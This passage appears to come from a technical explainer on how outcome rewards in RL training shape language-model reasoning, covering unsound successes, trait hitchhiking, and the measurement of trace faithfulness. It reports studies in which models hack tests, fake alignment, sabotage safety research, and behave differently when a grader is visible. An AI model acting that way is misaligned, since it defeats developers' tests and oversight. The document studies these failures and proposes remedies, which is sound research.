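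The effect varied across students and tasks. It was smaller in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and it reversed in Mistral-7B, a weak student whose accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% while its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. On short science questions, errors barely changed. Jiang and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest when a student is good enough to copy an expert's style and a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked.

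### When success favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a more optimistic view of outcome rewards. They prove that GRPO on average rewards sound reasoning, and penalises unsound reasoning, whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, s the success rate of sound traces, and u the success rate of unsound ones. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

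sound: (1 − p)(s − u)/σ

unsound: −p(s − u)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With the numbers from the opening example, σ = √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, so sound traces get 0.5 × 0.6/0.49 = +0.61 on average and unsound ones get −0.61. The theorem needs only that s is greater than u, and that the group contains both passes and fails.

The average for unsound traces is negative because 70% of them fail and get −1.22 each. An unsound trace that succeeds, however, gets +0.82, the same as a sound trace that succeeds. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning in general but encourages the kinds that happen to work.

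This is how the exploits in the first table can spread even though the condition holds at the start. Sound traces succeed 90% of the time, and the others, including exploits, about 33% of the time. But the exploits always pass, so they get a higher average advantage than the sound traces. After five rounds, exploits make up nearly all of the unsound traces, u has risen above 90%, and the condition no longer holds. The share of sound traces then starts to fall.

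In mathematics the condition is easy to meet. Wen and colleagues define sound reasoning as accurate and complete, and an accurate, complete solution nearly always ends in the right answer. It is harder to meet in at least three situations:

- The answer is easy to guess. If 80% of the answers in a set of yes/no questions are "yes", always guessing "yes" beats a careful method that runs out of space on 30% of the questions.
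- The checker rejects sound work, as when a hidden test demands a function name that the task never mentioned.
- The model has learned a false rule that happens to give the right answers on the training questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest that human feedback or examples from another model may be needed to correct it.

The same algebra applies to any feature of a trace. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why traces get longer during training. Outcome rewards therefore favour sound reasoning only to the extent that it correlates with success.

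### Counting only sound successes

To measure progress in reasoning, Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. If a model makes n attempts at a question, c of them have correct answers, and d of those are also sound, then

pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K)/C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Suppose that four of eight attempts are correct but only one is sound. Then pass@2 is 1 − 6/28 = 79%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28 = 25%.

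They used the measure to compare a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the model without RLVR caught up as K increased, as Yue and colleagues had found with many models. On CoT-Pass@K, the model with RLVR stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions.

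These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter model that judged whether each trace was sound. It judged every trace three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They checked some difficult cases by hand but give no overall error rate for the model's judgments.

At large K, even a low error rate can matter. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of unsound solutions, and a model writes 100 unsound solutions with the right answer to one question, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring three approvals helps only if the judge doesn't repeat its mistakes. The untrained model writes more unsound solutions, so wrong approvals should help it most and probably don't explain the trained model's lead. Wrong rejections could explain part of that lead if the judge is biased against the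 untrained model's way of writing.

Wen and colleagues also followed a training run from the beginning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly throughout, which supports their theorem. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Outcome labels can do little to correct those flaws once nearly every attempt passes.

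### Auditing a set of traces

A team can estimate how much unsound reasoning its own labels let through by reviewing a few hundred traces.

Successes and failures should be sampled separately and at random, with one trace per task so that a single odd task can't dominate. The sample should also include hard tasks, where unsound successes are concentrated. If 25% of 200 sampled successes are unsound, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%. Detecting a fall from 25% to 15% between two models with 80% power takes about 250 successes from each, or fewer if both models attempted the same tasks.

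Reviewers should decide in advance what counts as an error. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* instructs its judge to excuse mistakes that the model itself corrects, which seems right, because noticing a mistake is part of good reasoning. However, Ding and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on self-correction can itself count as a flaw. It also helps to record how serious each error is, so that a missing "x ≠ 0" doesn't count the same as a made-up answer.

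A blind step review splits every trace by the same rule and hides which model wrote it. The splitting rule has a large effect on the measured error rate. When Jiang and colleagues judged sentence-sized pieces instead of their usual steps, the error rates on 500 questions were 60.1% before training and 77.5% after, far above the rates for the usual steps. The rate rose after training with both ways of splitting, so comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates.

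Reviewers should also not see the correct answer, because a reviewer who knows the diagnosis may mark a reasonable alternative as an error. In their main audit, Jiang and colleagues found that the error rate for steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses rose by 30.7 points after training. When they hid the answer on a subset of 500 questions, the rise was about 10 points and no longer statistically clear, although the increase across all steps remained large.

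The judge saw one step at a time, which prevents a convincing story from hiding a false claim. But checking steps in isolation cannot reveal a missing one. A reviewer should therefore also read each trace as a whole and check whether each conclusion follows from the steps before it.

**Agreement.** Have two people review at least part of the sample independently. Raw agreement can mislead when most steps are fine, so report Cohen's kappa as well:

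κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two reviewers each flag 25% of steps at random, they will agree on 62.5% of steps by chance (0.25² + 0.75²). If they agree on 85%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.6. Two of the model judges in the medical audit had a κ of only 0.43.

A model judge can extend the review to thousands of traces, but the team should correct the judge's rates using the human sample. In the Miracle Steps study, Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered unsound. It also flagged 93 that people considered sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. These counts, from the paper's table, don't support its claim that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations.

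An audit should report both the share of successes that are unsound and the share of failures that are sound. Together with the overall success rate, these show whether Wen and colleagues' condition holds. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed, 25% of the successes are unsound and 12.5% of the failures are sound. The sound share of all attempts is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 50%. Sound attempts therefore succeed 0.45/0.50 = 90% of the time, and unsound ones 0.15/0.50 = 30%. An audit of successes alone can't produce these figures. An audit should also report the success rate for each common type of flaw, because one type may succeed more often than sound reasoning even if unsound reasoning as a whole succeeds less often.

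### Agents that succeed by careless or forbidden steps

The rates above come from mathematics and medical questions, and nothing suggests that they apply to agents. Ding and colleagues expect flawed processes to be more common and more troublesome in agent tasks, but leave the experiments to future work. The AgentLens study of "Lucky Passes" by coding agents is more relevant, but its score doesn't cover whether the agent's actions were safe or permitted.

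An agent that reasons soundly can easily succeed less often than a careless one, because precautions take time and steps. Suppose an agent has to change a live database within 50 steps. If it makes a backup first, it succeeds in 90% of attempts and runs out of steps in the other 10%. If it skips the backup, it succeeds in 95% of attempts and destroys data in the other 5%. Both kinds of failure are labelled 0, so training will favour skipping the backup.

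An audit of agents should cover actions as well as reasoning. For each action that changes something or opens private information, reviewers can ask whether the agent had permission and whether anything it had seen justified the risk. They need the tool results, since a deletion that looks reckless on its own may follow a check that the file was a copy. If reviewers often find the same forbidden step in successful attempts, the team can add a rule against it to the definition of success, as ThinkingBox does with company policies.

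### Rewarding sound reasoning

One remedy is to score the reasoning against a rubric. Miracle Steps used Gemini to write a ten-point rubric for each training problem, then trained a small model to score solutions against the rubrics. Its scores replaced the outcome reward. The model detected unsound reasoning behind correct answers better than an existing process reward model did, but 17.6% of the correct answers it gave full marks still came from unsound reasoning.

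Ding and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add a penalty. A sound success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a success with a detected flaw earns 0. In a GRPO group with one sound success, two flawed ones and five failures, the average reward is −0.5, and a flawed success gets an advantage of +0.71. With five sound successes, two flawed ones and one failure, the average is +0.5, and a flawed success gets −0.71. Training therefore encourages flawed successes while failures outnumber sound successes, and discourages them once sound successes outnumber failures, without a schedule.

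| | Rubric reward, 4 billion parameters | Penalty, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 57.9% to 83.9% | Average over six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8% |
| Sound answers, by model judge | Same measure, sound solutions only, from 26.7% to 62.6% | Unsound share on AIME 2025 from 10.9% to 1.7% |
| Unsound share of correct answers, by people | 152 of 403 (37.7%) to 153 of 457 (33.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) to 9 of 60 (15%) |

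In each column, the comparison is with the same model trained on outcome rewards. Both remedies improved the answers, but there is weaker evidence that they made the reasoning behind correct answers sounder. The differences found by human judges are small enough to be chance. The model judges found larger improvements, but these judges weren't independent of the training. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, and the judge in *FAPO* had supplied the training labels for the model that detected flaws.

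The rubric reward seems to have changed which flaws occur. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118. The rise in slips was largely because the model wrote out more checks and made mistakes in some of them. These counts leave out unsound solutions that Gemini had given full marks, so they don't include flaws the rubrics missed.

Ding and colleagues tried several penalties for flawed successes on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 32.1 with no penalty, and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 when the reward for a flawed success was reduced to 1/3, 0 and −1/3. (The paper's table lists 1/3 and −1/3 as penalties, but by its formula they are the rewards.) The harshest of these penalties worked best, which suggests that the early benefit of flawed successes is fairly small, at least for this model.

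*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a full reference solution instead of just the final answer, so it can reject a correct answer whose reasoning is wrong. When every attempt at a question fails, the judge also writes a report of the mistakes and the model tries again. The paper reports that an 8-billion-parameter model for text and images performed about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. The judge was also a 32-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from its mistake reports rather than from better detection of unsound successes. A judge with only one reference solution may also reject a valid solution that uses a different method.

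A penalty is the safer choice when an answer check is available, because it limits what a model can gain by fooling the judge. A wrong answer scores −1 however convincing its reasoning looks, and a correct answer with undetected flaws in its reasoning gets only the score it would have received from the outcome label. A rubric used alone could give a well-presented wrong solution a high score. Fine-grained scores can also cause problems. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the model learned to omit uncertain steps, leaving more logical jumps in its reasoning. Any reward for the text of a trace may also make that text a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

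Someone building a fixed dataset can discard the successes that a judge flags. In the Miracle Steps sample from the outcome-trained model, discarding everything Gemini flagged would have cut the share of unsound solutions from 37.7% to 3.7%, but it would also have removed 41 of the 251 sound solutions. Such filtering may do little for accuracy, since Yu and colleagues found that models trained on traces with small errors do almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Filtering is much more valuable if people will read the traces or rely on the claims in them.

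## Habits that success reinforces unintentionally

Training on successes makes a habit more common if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, whether or not it helped them succeed. A turn of phrase, a way of checking work or a tendency to agree with the user can spread this way without anyone meaning to reward it.

Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call the equivalent in language models *trait hitchhiking*. They describe it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection.

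### The Price equation

Let *s* be 1 if an attempt has the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the probability of that attempt after training divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old model's attempts is 1, because the new probabilities also have to sum to 1. The new rate of the habit is the average of ω × *s*, so

change in the habit = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

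where E is an average over the old model's attempts. The covariance is positive if attempts with the habit tend to gain probability.

Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed, and a habit appears in 40% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so in 30% of all attempts. If a developer keeps only the successes and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, each success becomes twice as likely (ω = 2) and each failure disappears (ω = 0). The average of ωs is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the habit's frequency rises by that amount, from 30% to 40%.

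For this kind of filtering, the equation reduces to

change = (1 − J) × (rate in successes − rate in failures)

where J is the success rate. The same gap of 20 points between successes and failures adds only 1 point to the habit if 95% of attempts succeed, but 19 points if 5% do.

A single round of selection can't show whether the habit helped. In the example, attempts with the habit succeed 67% of the time and attempts without it 43%. Perhaps the habit itself causes the difference. Or perhaps half of the attempts are careful and succeed 75% of the time, the other half are careless and succeed 25% of the time, and the habit appears in 50% of careful attempts and 10% of careless ones. Both explanations give the same 40% and 20%, but they lead to different results if the developer keeps selecting:

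| Rounds of selection | Habit that helps | Habit that only accompanies careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% |
| 3 | 62% | 49% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |

A habit that accompanies careful work without contributing to success stops spreading once nearly all of the work is careful. To find out sooner whether a habit contributes, a developer can instruct the model to avoid it and see whether the model succeeds less often.

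### Learning to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They trained the model three times under each condition, for 100 updates with eight attempts at each of 16 questions.

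Each trained model then answered 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The hints' effect was measured as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested something else. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect stayed near zero.

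Guessing among the sample question's four options would be right 25% of the time, while always following the hint would be right as often as the hint is. Following a hint that is right half the time therefore helps a small model that is poor at arithmetic, but it would hurt a model that could solve 90% of the questions itself, so training should teach the stronger model not to rely on the hint.

The paper defines a hitchhiker as any trait that spreads through selection without the reward explicitly targeting it. That includes both shortcuts, which help earn the reward, and traits like a fox's floppy ears, which only accompany whatever earned it. Following the hint earned the reward, so it was closer to a shortcut. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a famous shortcut of this kind. Researchers rewarded a video game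 agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Soubki and colleagues' simulation is a better example of true hitchhiking. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality score determined the chance of reward, and a separate trait was correlated with quality, positively or negatively, but had no effect on the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no response has can't spread in this way.

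In the hint experiment, the equation's estimate of the change was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change. This supports the estimation method, but it isn't much of a test of the theory, because the equation follows from the definition of ω. Calculating ω also requires the updated model's probabilities, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes and say that it doesn't forecast the rest of a training run.

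When developers measure a trait inside the model, the equation needs a second term, because training can change the internal activity that the same text produces. That term is the average of ω times the change in each attempt's score. Soubki and colleagues made it zero by freezing the first part of a 2-billion-parameter model and measuring 15 features there while they trained the rest on maths problems. Features that were initially more active in correct attempts generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first five of 20 updates, but accuracy kept rising afterwards.

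Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which parts of training drive such changes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these *training pressures* so that researchers can test competing explanations of why a trait grows. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports verifying the framework in several training pipelines and models. The team also evaluated anti-scheming training, which aims to stop a model from secretly pursuing its own goals.

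Separating these pressures matters because they need different remedies. A developer can stop a model from following hints by making the hints less reliable or the model better at arithmetic, but neither change would affect a habit that merely accompanies good work. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, a pattern's final frequency depends on how likely it was before selection, as well as on whether it leads to behaviour that training selects.

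### Reward hacking despite perfect labels

In the cases so far, the successful traces contained the unwanted habit. But three researchers showed in 2025 that training can increase reward hacking even when none of the training examples contains a hack.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write code that returned the wrong answer for that input. The researchers encouraged this by instructing the model to pass the tests even if it had to make special cases, and telling it that it would get no reward otherwise. A judging model classified 28% of the attempts as hacks.

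The researchers then built a training set without hacks. They sampled ten attempts per problem, chose ones that the judge rated honest, and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also read many of the traces, searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. Before fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on them, they deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking, so each trace appeared to answer an ordinary request.

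After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on honest attempts but left the instruction in place, it hacked less often than before fine-tuning.

The likely reason is in the traces. In one, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations". It then wrote a correct function, so the trace received the honest label. The model mentioned test cases in half of the training traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%.

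The Price equation explains part of this. A model that has just read an instruction to pass the tests at all costs will probably write about tests more than it would after an ordinary request. Training it to imitate those traces after an ordinary request makes thoughts about tests more common. But the equation doesn't explain the hacks. A model that copied the training set exactly would never hack, so the hacks must come from how the model generalised. One reader of the results suggested that fine-tuning changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the answers then tend to follow the reasoning.

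The labels were perfect only in the sense that none of the chosen solutions made special cases for the tests, so the code could still be wrong. One of the paper's ten randomly chosen examples is a function that should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 4 instead of 0 for the sorted list 0, 0, 1, 1.

Other readers raised several objections:

- Some problems may offer little opportunity to hack. The filter would keep those problems, and on them, talking about hacking may be as close as a model gets to doing it. The researchers replied that sampling ten attempts often gave them an honest one even on problems where the model hacked a lot. They had not yet tried choosing traces that didn't mention tests, but expected this to reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for other models.
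- The judge might have missed more hacks. This seems unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was necessary.
- The researchers reported that their honest examples led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. In the ordinary training, however, the prompts still contained the instruction to hack, which may have taught the model to hack only when told to. That makes the comparison less striking.
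- Nobody had trained a model on the programs without the reasoning. This would be the most direct test of whether the traces caused the increase.

The effect also depends on the model. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. Still, every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. The researchers said that deleting instructions is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Their result matters most to people who build datasets, because they often generate traces with one prompt and train with another to make a model behave as if the first prompt were always there.

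### Habits that leave no visible sign

A careful reader could have noticed the talk about tests in those traces, but a model can also pick up a trait from another model through text that seems unrelated to it. This is called *subliminal learning*. In the best-known experiment, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

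The same effect can occur with reasoning traces, including those filtered for correct answers. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* reports that the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, found that traits passed between models through number sequences, code and mathematical reasoning. The models generally had to share a starting point or have closely matched base models, and traits didn't pass reliably between unrelated ones.

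Given this restriction, subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's honest traces also made other models hack more than they did after training with the instruction in place. Subliminal learning may have added to the increase in GPT-4o-mini itself, where the effect was strongest.

If the teacher and student models come from the same family, checking the traces' answers and searching them for suspicious words are not enough. The student's behaviour needs testing after training, on subjects unrelated to the traces.

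### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

A habit learned on coding tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025 with a pretrained model that they taught about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where it learned to cheat, as expected.

*When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, by arngrimr, quotes Anthropic's summary, which reports "a sharp increase in all our misalignment evaluations" at the point where the model learned to hack. The model pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful goals of its own, and it tried to sabotage research on AI safety, though nobody had trained it to do either.

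A later Anthropic study found that learned cheating spread less to other behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

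The two studies trained their models differently, so it isn't clear why the results differ. The later study does show how a safety test can miss a habit. If a model misbehaves only when it expects a grade, a test that looks like an ordinary conversation won't detect it.

One possible explanation for such behaviour is that training on outcomes teaches a model to care about pleasing its grader. Højmark and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They take copies of a model from different stages of RLVR, use synthetic documents to teach each copy that its grader favours one thing and another authority, such as its users or the law, favours another, and see whose preferences it follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found none. RLVR therefore doesn't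 seem to inevitably push a model towards pleasing its grader, although one replication on one model can't show how often it does.

### Reducing the unwanted habits

The most direct remedy is to repair the tasks and checkers so that models can't cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing hacks during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Such repairs require the kind of auditing that found so many faults in coding benchmarks, and they don't help with habits that appear in traces that succeed without cheating.

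*Inoculation prompting*, which takes much less work, means stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this task. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that changing one line of the prompt reduced wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. When hacking is permitted, the model is less likely to learn from it that it is the kind of model that breaks rules.

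This is almost the reverse of the GPT-4o-mini experiment, where the model wrote its traces with permission to hack. The researchers then removed that permission from the prompt, so thoughts about hacking looked like the model's normal response to the request. Dataset builders can avoid this mismatch by training with the prompt that produced the traces, or by generating the traces with the prompt they plan to use.

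Developers can also train good habits directly. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in subjects including health, law and engineering, and mixed a small amount of this data into a model's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which included tests of reward hacking and sycophancy. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking. The count of 44 doesn't measure the size of the improvements, but the spread across subjects suggests that good habits, like bad ones, can generalise.

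Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

In the earlier example, attempts with the habit had an average reward of 0.67 and attempts without it 0.43. Subtracting a penalty of λ = 0.24 from the reward of each attempt with the habit would make the averages equal, and a larger penalty would make the habit rarer. This wasn't tested in that example. A penalty seems safest for habits in a model's actions or answers, such as following a wrong hint. If it applies to written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning a plan while still carrying it out.

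| Remedy | Reported effect | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent hacking during training | Prevented wider misalignment | Auditing and repairing tasks |
| Inoculation prompting | Wider misalignment down 75% to 90% | One line in the prompt, but the hacking continues |
| Keep the original prompt in training | GPT-4o-mini hacked less after training instead of more | Storing the prompts |
| Train beneficial traits | Better results on 44 of 53 benchmarks | A new dataset and a way to score it |
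| Remove traces that mention tests | Untested, with a predicted reduction of 40% to 70% | Another check on every trace, and fewer traces |
| Penalise the habit | Untested | A reliable detector, and a risk of hiding the habit |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. A developer who finds hacking in a training run should probably repair the tasks first and then use inoculation prompting for the faults that remain, because the prompting adds little work. Inoculation prompting would be a poor substitute for the repairs, since a coding agent that cheats on nearly every task isn't much use even if it behaves well in conversation.

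### What to monitor

Before training, a team can measure how often each habit appears in the starting model's successes and failures, and use the difference to predict which habits the first rounds will reinforce. Habits worth measuring include mentioning tests or graders, agreeing with the user, claiming to have checked something, and skipping a precaution. If a habit appears in 40% of successes and 20% of failures, about 80 successes and 80 failures are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Rare habits require much larger samples, such as about 4,700 of each to detect a difference between 1% and 0.5%.

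A test of whether a habit is linked to success should compare attempts at the same task. Suppose a habit appears in 40% of attempts at an easy task and 20% of attempts at a hard one, and has nothing to do with success on either. If the model attempts both tasks equally often and solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10%, the habit appears in 38% of successes and 22% of failures. GRPO compares attempts within each task, so on average it would not reinforce the habit. But a dataset of all the successes would contain the habit more often than the model's own attempts do, because most of the successes come from the easy task. Keeping the same number of successful traces from each task avoids this.

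During training, the team should repeat the measurements at regular intervals on a fixed set of held-out tasks, because a single check at the end may not show when a habit appeared. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across the steps of a reinforcement learning run and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear.

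Some habits appear only when triggered, so part of the held-out set should vary the likely triggers. Soubki and colleagues' pairs of wrong hints are a good example, because the question stays the same and only the suggestion changes. A team worried about behaviour like Hacker Opus's could give the model the same request twice, once as an ordinary message and once with a visible grader.

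## Whether the trace shows what produced the result

Reading traces for signs of a bad habit works only if the traces show how the model reached its results. A trace can contain a sound argument and still not show this, as with the thought spliced into the moto trace.

Suppose a model remembers the answer to a competition problem, writes out a valid proof and then states the answer. Anyone can check the proof, but the model would have given the same answer without it. A second model relies on its trace when it simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, but that method is unsound. A third model may rely on notes too terse for anyone else to follow. All three attempts pass if their final answers are correct, because the label depends only on the outcome.

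Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it accurately reflects why the model gave its answer. A trace can influence the answer without being faithful. For example, a model that sees the hint "Another person suggested D" may write an argument for D, and writing it may make the model more confident in D. The trace is still unfaithful if it leaves out the hint.

### Measuring reliance and checkability

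Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure the two properties separately. (This is not the team that trained models on wrong answers.) Their measure of reliance is the *causal importance of reasoning*, or CIR. Take a question, a trace of T tokens and the answer that the model gave. Cut the trace off after k tokens, force the model to answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. With the whole trace, that probability is p_T. Then

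CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and r of a yes/no event,

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1.

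Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 408. With four cuts instead of one at every token, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the trace kept | Chance of "408" if the model works it out | JS | Chance of "408" if the model already knew | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Half | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |
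| All | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.30 | | 0 |

A low CIR can also mean that the model reached its answer early in the trace. Suppose it works out the answer in the first fifth and spends the rest checking it. With ten evenly spaced cuts, only the earliest one changes the probability, so CIR is 0.53/10, or about 0.05. The model relied on its reasoning, but its score is close to that of a model that ignored it. A CIR of almost exactly zero is better evidence that the model had decided before it started writing.

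The measure of checkability is the *sufficiency of reasoning*, or SR. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. They then ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer from the remaining text t′, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

One of the paper's tasks starts with a grid of numbers, with 8 5 5 in the top row and 7 6 4 below. The model has to reverse each row and keep the last two columns. If the trace only describes a plan to "apply each operation in order", the second model can't work out the answer without the question. Its answers with and without the question will probably differ, which gives an SR of 0. If the trace writes out the reversed rows, 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, and then the instruction to keep the last two columns, the second model can reach 5 8 and 6 7 with or without the question,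 which gives an SR of 1.

SR is lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a trace can score 1 without containing every necessary step. The formula also compares the second model's two answers only with each other, so a trace that clearly leads to a wrong answer scores 1. This is appropriate for measuring whether an outsider can follow the reasoning, but it means that SR doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

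### What outcome rewards did to small models

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle tasks and rewarded only its answers. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

The results show that a developer can't infer better traces from better answers. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains in accuracy, SR fell 63% of the time. But neither measure fell on a majority of all the tasks, so the results don't show that outcome rewards usually damage traces.

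The starting model's CIR on a task partly predicted its CIR after training (a correlation of 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for SR (0.62).

The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the copies did about as well, averaging 5 points higher in accuracy. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was ahead by 18 points. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the definition of CIR. If a model can learn a task equally well without writing anything, the outcome reward does little to encourage useful reasoning.

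Two remedies helped. In one, the researchers chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain its solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations, without training it on the final answers, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The values below are approximate:

| Explanations used before reinforcement learning | Final CIR | Final SR |
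|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The model could apparently benefit from written reasoning on these tasks but rarely produced the right kind by itself. Collecting 64 explanations takes little effort, so the remedy is easy to try.

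The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward:

reward = outcome + α × SR, or reward = outcome + β × CIR

With α or β set to 1, both measures rose, whichever one the researchers rewarded, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and SR still improved.

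With α = 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace can receive as much reward as a right answer with a vague one. That didn't reduce accuracy here, but a developer could avoid the problem by giving the bonus only for correct answers. The bonus can't teach a model to solve a task it almost never gets right, and accuracy on such tasks did not reliably improve.

### Larger models and longer tasks

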